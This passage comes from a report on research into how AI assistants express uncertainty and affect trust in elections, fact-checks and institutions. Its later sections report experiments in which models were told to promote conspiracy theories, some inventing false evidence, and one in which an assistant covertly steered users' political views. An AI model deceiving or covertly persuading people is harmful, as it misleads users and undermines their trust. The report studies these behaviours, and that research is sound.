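Other research on ranges is less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that across several American studies, 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number.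 People may react differently to uncertainty about something that has already happened.

An assistant can apply this research most directly to questions about quantities. During a count, it could say that between 85,000 and 95,000 ballots remain, instead of saying that the number is uncertain. It is less clear that the same advice applies to a statement such as "there is a 5 percent chance that this video is fake", because none of these experiments tested statements about how likely a claim is to be true.

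### What readers think an assistant knows

Even when a model has a fairly good internal measure of its own accuracy, readers may not be able to tell from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and they answered exam or trivia questions, most of which the participants could not easily answer themselves.

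Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 78 percent for the model's internal confidence and 50 percent for guessing.

Participants were also more confident when given long explanations than short ones, but no better at spotting mistakes. This matters because an assistant can easily produce four fluent paragraphs about a video even when it lacks information about the video's origin.

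The wording of explanations strongly affected participants' confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "somewhat sure" and highest with "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants estimated the model's accuracy much more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

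But participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Well-matched wording helped people see when an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. An assistant that expresses doubt about a recording should therefore also say where to find more evidence.

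### Confidence labels and source labels

A developer could instead display an assistant's confidence as a label next to the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels in June 2025 on 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One wrong answer, for example, recommended watering a snake plant every day. Some answers had no label, while others had a high or low confidence rating, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

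The labels had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was right changed the ratings by about the same amount.

The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Differences between the types of label disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and confident errors were particularly damaging to trust. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence labels may be better.

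That advice is risky when the question is about a disputed recording. If an assistant gives a genuine video a low confidence rating to protect its reputation, the person in the video can more easily dismiss the video as fake. It is safer to aim for an accurate rating, even though the assistant will lose some trust when it occasionally makes a confident error.

The experiment can't show how well accurate ratings would work. The researchers assigned high and low ratings to right and wrong answers alike, so the ratings gave no information about which answers were right. Each participant also saw only one answer. Someone who used a well-calibrated assistant for months might learn that answers it rates at 90 percent deserve more trust than those it rates at 60 percent.

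The eight users the researchers interviewed disagreed about what a confidence rating meant. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, some the share of the answer that was accurate, and some how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview. A person who thinks "85 percent" means the answer has already been checked has less reason to look further than one who expects the assistant to be wrong 15 times in 100.

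Most of the users interviewed preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, "high" or "low" ratings produced slightly more initial trust than percentages. That extra trust isn't a good reason to prefer the ratings, since many of the answers were wrong.

### What happens when people think an assistant is biased?

Politicians in both American parties have accused AI models of bias, and DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effects of such accusations in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They recruited 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each participant then had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of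 the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing, a quarter read a general warning that AI can be biased, and a quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same warning about training data, along with facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed. Republicans in this group read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund.

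Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken claim by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. After the shorter warning of partisan bias, the reduction was 23 percent smaller than without a warning. The general warning had no clear effect. The share of participants who fully reversed their view fell from 34.4 percent without a warning to 22.1 percent after the strong one.

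People who had read the strong warning kept paying attention, and they wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers made the same assistant look hostile to either party by choosing which true facts about Altman to mention.

A politician could likewise call an assistant biased when it correctly confirms an embarrassing recording. This might work like calling the recording fake, without anyone having to discuss the recording. But even the strong warning left almost three-quarters of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact. The experiment concerned economic policy and measured beliefs immediately after one conversation, so people might react differently to an assistant's verdict on an election or on their own candidate.

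### An assistant's sources and its apparent side

An explicit accusation may matter more than a visible political slant. He and colleagues gave their chatbot a left-leaning version and a right-leaning one, each with its own instructions and news sources. Most participants recognised the slant, but correct verdicts from either version raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. The main exception was in the first experiment, where trust in a true headline that participants found politically unwelcome rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them.

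When participants in the second experiment chose their own chatbot, 89 percent of liberals and 75 percent of moderates picked the left-leaning version, and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, so people who picked a chatbot that leaned their way didn't all get equally good answers. On X, how people respond to Grok's fact-checks already depends partly on their party.

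Research on human fact-checkers also suggests that corrections work less well on people who distrust the fact-checkers, but still have some effect. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels reduced sharing of false headlines by about 25 percent. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reduction was still more than 16 percent.

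An assistant can also lose trust by taking a position that doesn't match the side it seems to be on. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

Participants trusted AI most after talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Compared with that group, trust was 0.50 points lower when a chatbot from their own party disagreed, and 0.45 points lower when one from the opposing party agreed. It was only 0.26 points lower when a chatbot from the opposing party disagreed, as people would expect it to. Agreeing with the user was therefore not enough to earn trust. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

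This reaction is the reverse of how people ought to treat human witnesses. A witness who speaks against their own side, as Trump's attorney general did about the 2020 election, is more convincing because they have a motive to say the opposite. A chatbot with a party label has no such motive. Participants also thought the chatbots with unexpected views represented their parties less accurately, and may have seen them as poor imitations.

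Most assistants don't claim to support a party, so the finding applies to them only if users assign them one. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that inconsistency also lowers trust. People trusted a chatbot less when it always opposed them, and they found it less trustworthy when it changed sides after they had changed their minds. An assistant that revises its view of a video should therefore name the new evidence that changed it.

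### How Community Notes tests agreement between opponents

X's Community Notes offer a way to test whether people with different politics accept the same AI-written correction. X chooses which notes to display using a bridging algorithm, which selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, not just by a majority of raters.

The algorithm first estimates each rater's leaning from past ratings, without asking about politics. In practice, the main division it finds is close to the one between left and right. It then models each rating as the sum of four parts:

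rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The last part accounts for support that comes from political agreement. The remainder, the note's helpfulness, is roughly the support it would get from a rater in the middle.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The last column is a simplified score that leaves out the overall average and the raters' generosity.

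| | Helpful, left-leaning raters | Helpful, right-leaning raters | Helpful, all raters | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 0.7 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but Note B gets the higher score because both sides support it. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a few friendly raters can't easily get a note displayed.

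### The field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a program that wrote 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. It used one model to search for evidence and another to decide whether a note was justified and to write it. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same set of posts. Raters could see that the program's notes were AI-written because X labelled them.

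Raters scored the AI-written notes higher than the human-written ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among both neutral and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. This is good evidence that right-leaning raters accepted AI-written notes about as readily as human-written ones, but not that they clearly preferred them. When the same person rated an AI-written and a human-written note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time. The AI-written note was rated higher in 54 percent of the remaining comparisons.

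Raters praised the AI-written notes for good sources more often than human-written notes, and less often criticised them as argumentative. The program had instructions to look for sources across the political spectrum, and it cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of human notes. But raters more often called the AI-written notes unnecessary, often because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion. It also had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the posts most relevant to disputed recordings.

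X displayed 13 percent of the AI-written notes and 18 percent of the human-written ones. Timing may explain much of the gap, because the program could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI-written notes scored slightly higher than the human-written ones, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many notes would qualify for display was too small to be reliable.

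These ratings measure acceptance, not accuracy. Two sides can agree on a note that is wrong. Critical raters marked AI-written and human notes as incorrect about equally often. The test also had no unlabelled AI-written notes, so it can't show whether the AI label raised or lowered the ratings.

People may accept these notes partly because other people control which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues that the system's legitimacy comes from the community's ratings, whoever wrote the note. Glauser reports related research in which Americans found panels of ordinary people at least as trustworthy as experts if the panels were large, politically balanced and able to discuss the case. An assistant's private replies have no such check, so the ratings on X don't show that people from both sides would accept them equally well.

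Human control may also become harder to maintain. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes human contributors as the system's "ultimate authority". But Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report by Indicator that eight AI programs were writing half of all notes. People would still choose which notes X displays, but mostly from notes written by a few programs.

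### Which ways of expressing doubt does the evidence favour?

The evidence favours an assistant expressing doubt specifically and matching it to how likely the answer is to be right. Vague statements of uncertainty lowered trust more than giving a range did, and people barely noticed single hedging words. A general warning about AI bias made no clear difference to how persuaded people were. An assistant should also keep its explanation short, because extra length can make a weak answer seem stronger.

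It makes sense for an assistant to say which way the evidence points before it says what it could not verify. Bare uncertainty has raised belief in false headlines in one experiment and lowered trust in true ones in another, so its effect is hard to predict. If the assistant gives a percentage, it should explain what the percentage means. An answer about a fairly well-supported video might read:

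> This video is probably genuine. I expect about 85 of every 100 videos with this much support to be real. A second recording shows the same scene, but I couldn't find out who filmed either one. The broadcaster that first showed the video may be able to tell you.

No experiment described here tested an answer like this one. The advice combines results about unemployment figures, trivia questions and news headlines, and people may react differently to a video of a politician they support. It is also unclear whether numbers or words work better in a conversation. Ranges did well in the British experiments, but the American AI users initially trusted a percentage slightly less than a plain rating.

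To settle this, researchers could show people a mixture of real and fake recordings, each with an accurate estimate from an assistant, and vary only how the assistant words its doubt. They would need to measure whether people got better at telling real from fake, because a wording that raised trust in every answer would also raise trust in the wrong ones. They should also show each person many answers, with feedback, to test whether people learn what the estimates mean. Until then, developers have better evidence about which hedges to avoid than about which to use.

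## Do AI answers change trust in institutions?

People can stop believing a false claim about an institution without trusting the institution any more. A voter who learns that dead people did not swing the vote in New Mexico may still suspect the voting machines or resent the election office for its long queues. Most experiments with AI have measured belief in a particular claim. Only a few have also measured anything like trust in an institution, and they found weaker effects on it than on belief in the claim.

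### Warning voters before they meet a rumour

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they encounter it. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could write the warnings. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned each of 4,293 registered voters one of five election rumours, on subjects such as hacking and inaccurate voter rolls. About half the voters first read an AI-written article refuting their rumour, and the rest read one about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article endorsing their rumour.

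On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour ended about half a point lower in the prebunked group, who had read the refutation, than in the comparison group. Most of this difference arose because belief in the comparison group rose, from 4.89 to 5.32. Belief in the prebunked group fell only slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78.

Confidence that officials would count ballots accurately across the country fell in both groups after participants read an article attacking the election. It dropped from 6.62 to 6.25 without prebunking and from 6.69 to 6.52 with it. Prebunking roughly halved the drop, and the 0.19-point gain the study reports reflects this smaller decline rather than a rise in confidence.

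A week later, the prebunked group still believed the rumours less, but its advantage in confidence was no longer detectable. Articles that people helped refine worked no better than those the model wrote alone, so an election office could produce such articles quickly when a new rumour appears.

In a larger experiment closer to the election, the same team surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024 (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). Between 11 and 15 November, after Trump had won, 4,385 of them answered again. Some voters read AI-written articles, while others talked to a scripted chatbot that presented the same material and answered questions. The comparison group read or talked about neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles containing rumours, either about non-citizens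 voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls.

The table shows the effect of prebunking, in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Immediately | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours that the material refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |

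The gain in confidence was small compared with the divide between the parties. Before the experiment, Democrats' confidence in the national count averaged 8.4 and Republicans' 5.8. Prebunking raised Republicans' confidence by about 0.25 points, the largest gain in any group but about a tenth of the gap.

Prebunking also did not significantly change voters' confidence that officials would correctly count their own ballot or the ballots in their county. Linegar and colleagues note that the rumours were about fraud large enough to swing a state, so refuting them had little bearing on the local polling place. This suggests that the material corrected a specific worry rather than simply making people feel better about elections in general.

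The experiment provides little evidence on whether a chatbot works better than an article. The researchers planned to give articles to only 10 percent of participants, and that group had 624 people, about half of them in the comparison condition. Articles did about as well as chatbots against rumours. Chatbots had a larger estimated effect on confidence than articles, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference.

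Both formats drew on election security information from CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency. This kind of prebunking therefore passes on an official account and deserves only as much trust as the agency behind it. The experiments used rumours the researchers had already judged false, so they did not test what happens when the official account is wrong.

### Did the gain in confidence really fade?

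Linegar and colleagues attribute the weaker result after the election to the winner effect, in which supporters of the winning side start to trust the count more. In their statistical model, the gap between Republicans and other voters shifted by about a point in the Republicans' favour once the result was known, roughly six times the immediate effect of prebunking.

But the winner effect should not by itself erase a difference between two randomly chosen groups, since both contain about the same share of Trump supporters. It mainly makes answers vary more, so a small difference is harder to detect. The margin of error nearly doubled between the two surveys, partly because fewer people answered the later one. The later estimate is compatible with a true effect from about −0.06 to +0.21. That range includes zero, but also the original gain of 0.16, so the experiment can't show that the gain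 disappeared.

The earlier experiment is better evidence that the gain in confidence fades. Both of its surveys took place before the election, so the outcome could not have affected the answers, yet the gain was no longer detectable after a week. Forgetting, or a week of other election news, may be enough to explain this.

In both experiments, the effect on belief in the rumours lasted longer than the effect on confidence in the national count. A refutation gives people something definite to remember, such as the reason a voter roll lists someone as 150 years old. Confidence in a national count is based on many impressions, and people form new ones every day. To keep people's trust, an election office would probably have to keep giving them reasons for it.

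### Talking to people who already believe

People may have believed a rumour for years before they ask an AI assistant about it. *Dialogues on Democracy* describes two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Before the 2024 election, an AI system talked with them about the specific claim each had described. In one version, it gave facts tailored to the claim, and in another it also appealed to the person's values.

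Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong did. Neither version was clearly more effective than the other. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, although theirs also had the furthest to fall. These results concern belief in a fraud claim, not whether the same Republicans came to trust election officials.

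Claims about the 2020 election are relatively easy for a model to answer, because courts, auditors and reporters have spent years examining them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a harder case. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was known about the first gunman's motives. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of a representative American sample had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11 percent believed it.

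The analysis covered 472 people who held a conspiracy theory about the attack on Trump and 1,042 who held one about Kirk's death. Participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it. Half then talked with a Google Gemini model instructed to argue them out of it. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

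The table shows how much more the conversation changed answers than each alternative did, in points out of 100.

| Outcome and comparison | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory, compared with the pet debate | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief in own theory, compared with the fact list | −5.6 | −6.5 |
| Trust in the official explanation, compared with the pet debate | +2.4 (not significant) | +5.1 |
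| Trust in the official explanation, compared with the fact list | −0.1 (not significant) | +2.2 (not significant) |

The conversations clearly reduced belief in both cases, and by more than the list of facts did. They raised trust in the official explanation only in the Kirk experiment, where the list may have raised it nearly as much. An institution that wants people to accept its account may therefore get much of the benefit by publishing a short, well-sourced list of facts.

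In July 2024 there was hardly an official explanation to trust, because officials had said little beyond admitting that security had failed. The director of the Secret Service, the agency that protects presidents and candidates, resigned on 23 July while the experiment was still running. Someone who stopped believing the shooting was staged but also came to trust the Secret Service less would have been right to do both. The experiment could not have recorded that loss of trust, because its questions covered the explanation and not the agency.

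The Kirk experiment also shows a risk of using AI in the days after an event. In 34 conversations, the model produced the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before he died. The researchers kept these conversations in their analysis, and excluding them barely changed the immediate results. But if a model denies a real killing while arguing against conspiracy theories about it, a suspicious user could reasonably take the denial as a sign of a cover-up.

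### Which part of the conversation changes minds?

A chatbot might persuade people because it seems neutral, is patient and polite, or has good arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separated these explanations by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model.

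| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People thought they were in a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gave answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI tried to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2** | |
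| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. People who distrusted AI still changed their minds a good deal, though somewhat less than others, so the result doesn't depend on people treating the model as an authority.

The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality might still add a point or two. The single message kept an estimated 79 percent of a full conversation's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58 to 100 percent. This fits Linegar and colleagues' findings on articles and suggests that much of the benefit comes from a good written answer, with or without a chatbot to discuss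 it.

The Trump experiment is consistent with this explanation, even though the model had few facts to offer. The researchers found that it relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It spent more time explaining that little was known, asking what evidence would support the theory and recommending reliable sources. Pointing out that a claim has no evidence is also an argument. In the version that failed in *Just the Facts*, the model could use neither evidence nor reasoning.

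If an assistant changes people's beliefs mainly through the facts it gives, its effect should depend on whether it has the right ones. Anyone who can supply convincing facts, true or invented, could then change people's beliefs too.

### Do people get better at judging new claims?

Some of the experiments found effects on claims that the AI never discussed. In the 2026 study by Linegar and colleagues, voters who read or heard about one kind of rumour also believed the other kind less, by almost half a point. After a second gunman threatened Trump in September 2024, Costello and Rabb's team questioned 270 people who had held a theory about the July attack. Those who had talked with the model about the July attack had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the September one.

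In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment a month later, the conversations had not reduced conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower on a 100-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

Discernment depends on accepting true claims as well as rejecting false ones, so lower belief in new rumours doesn't necessarily mean it has improved. In the 2024 prebunking experiment, the articles increased belief in accurate facts about elections. This is some evidence that they didn't make readers more doubtful in general, though the facts were about the subject the articles had covered.

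*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement more directly. Over a month, 67 people looked at news headlines with pictures, half real and half AI-generated, and said which were real. They discussed their answers with a model that could search the web and tried to correct their mistakes. Then they judged new items on their own.

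Accuracy rose by 21 percent on average while people had the model's help. Without it, accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because people missed more fakes. The researchers suspect that participants had come to depend on the model.

The evidence for dependence is weak, though. Everyone in the study used the model, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have done worse anyway, perhaps from boredom. Each person also judged only a few new items at a time. The stronger finding is that people showed no sign of improvement after a month of corrections. The model explained why a particular picture was fake, which probably did little to help people judge the next one.

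The study also made the model look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Before the study began, the researchers removed six of 55 news items because the model had judged them wrongly. Someone who relies on an assistant for real news would encounter such items, and would have to notice the assistant's mistakes without any practice at judging news unaided.

### The same method can spread false beliefs

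In all the experiments so far, researchers told the model to argue for the accurate side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also told models to argue for conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. They found that 91 percent of the theories were false and 2 percent were true.

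With its normal safeguards in place, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for the theory as against it, raising belief by 11.9 points out of 100 and lowering it by 12.9. In a version of the experiment without safeguards, people rated the model's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it was misleading them. They evidently could not tell this from the conversation.

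The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about one conversation in seven, the model did not promote a theory it had been told to promote, often because it ended up arguing against the theory while presenting the facts.

Even so, the model could mislead readers by mentioning suspicious details and leaving out the innocent explanation, and checking each sentence would find no errors. For example, someone promoting a fraud theory could accurately report that a candidate's lead vanished overnight without mentioning that officials had counted postal ballots last.

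In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the models were told to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

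GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people ended up believing it less. The other three models followed their instructions. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini while making far fewer false claims, which also suggests that a model can mislead people without many false claims. All four models have since been replaced, but the results show that a company can build a capable model that mostly refuses such instructions, and that other companies had not done so.

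Some of the findings suggest that truth has an advantage. When a model later corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Very large changes of mind were also more common after arguments against a theory than after arguments for it. When people wrote a social media post and said whether they would share it, arguments against a theory affected their posts much more than arguments for it did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

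However, the researchers who had arranged the deception corrected it straight after the conversation. Someone misled by an assistant at home would have to come across a correction and recognise that it applied to them.

### Persuasion about candidates and policies

Two large studies from 2025 found that AI models were similarly persuasive on ordinary political questions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less, including Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model and Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris one. The effect was larger than researchers typically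 find for video advertisements, and about a third of it lasted more than a month.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Both increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. They worked by getting models to present more information, but they also made models less accurate. One likely reason is that a model made to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

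A developer who trains an assistant to defend a sound institution as convincingly as possible might therefore get one that makes more errors about it. Instructing the assistant to be truthful does not fully solve this problem. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" because their knowledge covers some subjects better than others.

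A warning can reduce how much talking with a model changes people's political views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants saw a short notice before they talked with a model about politics. It explained that developers or others can instruct models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in people's views by about half without significantly reducing their trust in AI.

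Nobody knows whether such a notice would help people resist false claims while still accepting true ones. Orchinik and Rand used contested political questions, most of which have reasonable arguments on each side. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly make its factual arguments less persuasive, though the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that accusing ChatGPT of partisan bias made people less willing to accept a correct answer, so a notice that protects people from manipulation could also keep them from correcting a mistaken belief.

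### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers gathered nearly all this evidence by paying people to discuss an assigned subject with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups.

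For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The single open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that if basic income had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one point, though the second estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

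One reason is that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the hidden persuasion group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who had more conversations that mentioned basic income were no more persuaded. A brief aside about basic income in an answer about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a long discussion of it.

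Users in the hidden persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might have more effect, but its attempts would also be easier to detect.

The experiment eases one worry, that a company could quietly change millions of people's politics through answers about other things. It covered only one policy, which few people feel strongly about, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive subjects. They also acknowledge that training a model to persuade, or giving it search results from slanted sources, might work better than instructions alone.

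This result is less informative about disputed evidence. Someone who asks an assistant whether a video of a minister is genuine has raised the subject and wants an answer. That is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden asides, although nobody has instructed the assistant to change the person's mind. Hidden influence seems to work better when people are already talking about the subject. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media during the first four weeks, hidden instructions to present it favourably moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

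Few people ask such questions on any given day. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude conversations from the last week of September 2026, which found that only about 0.5 percent of American conversations concerned elections or voting. That share would presumably rise after a disputed result. But the effects measured in paid experiments apply only to people who ask, so even a large effect on them could barely change the national average. If 5 percent of voters asked an assistant about a rumour and their confidence in the count rose by 0.16 points, average confidence among all voters would rise by 0.008 points.

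### Institutions other than elections, and trust that ought to fall

None of these experiments reports an effect on trust in a particular court, police force or health agency. The closest measures are confidence in the vote count and trust in the official explanation of a shooting. Linegar and colleagues also asked about confidence in government, but only as a secondary outcome. In *Just the Facts*, 70 people talked with a model about the American medical system, but only as a neutral comparison for the conversations about conspiracy theories.

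The findings on elections may not apply to these other institutions. Many people have dealt with a doctor or a police officer, and they will weigh an assistant's answer against that experience. Prebunking also did not significantly change voters' confidence in their own ballots, the most personal of the election measures. Research on procedural justice suggests that people judge courts partly by how judges treat those who appear before them, and refuting a false claim about a verdict would not change that part of their judgement.

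The experiments also did not test whether trust falls when an institution has failed. All the claims used were false or had no good evidence behind them, so higher trust was always the right direction. Costello and Rabb's team acknowledge that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies. They hope AI would fail to talk people out of believing in those, at least when evidence is available, but they did not test this.

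In the British Post Office scandal, a true claim met researchers' definition of a conspiracy theory, which is a claim that powerful people are acting together in secret. A sub-postmaster who said in 2012 that the Post Office was hiding faults in its computer system was making such a claim. A model instructed to argue against it could have pointed to hundreds of convictions and the lack of proof. In the experiments, these kinds of argument reduced belief.

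Experiments that use only false allegations can't show whether an assistant raises trust in an institution after every allegation or lowers it when an allegation is true.

To tell them apart, researchers could randomly assign people to ask about either a documented failure or a false accusation against the same institution, with a comparison group for each. A study of practical size could be enough. Linegar and colleagues studied about 5,200 people and estimated an effect on confidence with a standard error of 0.039 points. If the same number of people were divided between true and false allegations, the standard error for the difference between the two effects would be roughly twice as large, about 0.08. If trust rose by 0.16 points after the false allegation and fell by 0.16 after the true one, the difference would be 0.32, which is four times the standard error and easy to detect.

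## Should an assistant try to protect trust in institutions?

An assistant that raises trust in an election office after every allegation, true or false, may be doing what its developer wanted. Some people think a responsible assistant should defend lawful institutions. Others think it should only list what each side says, and still others think it should report the evidence, whether that raises or lowers trust.

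### Three policies

Under a protective policy, an assistant tries to raise trust in lawful institutions. In the best version, it never lies, but it chooses and orders true facts to that end. Supporters can argue that most fraud allegations against a competent election office are false, and that auditors and courts exist to catch the true ones. A chatbot that knows about one clip is in a poor position to do their job, and could do damage by spreading doubt while they work.

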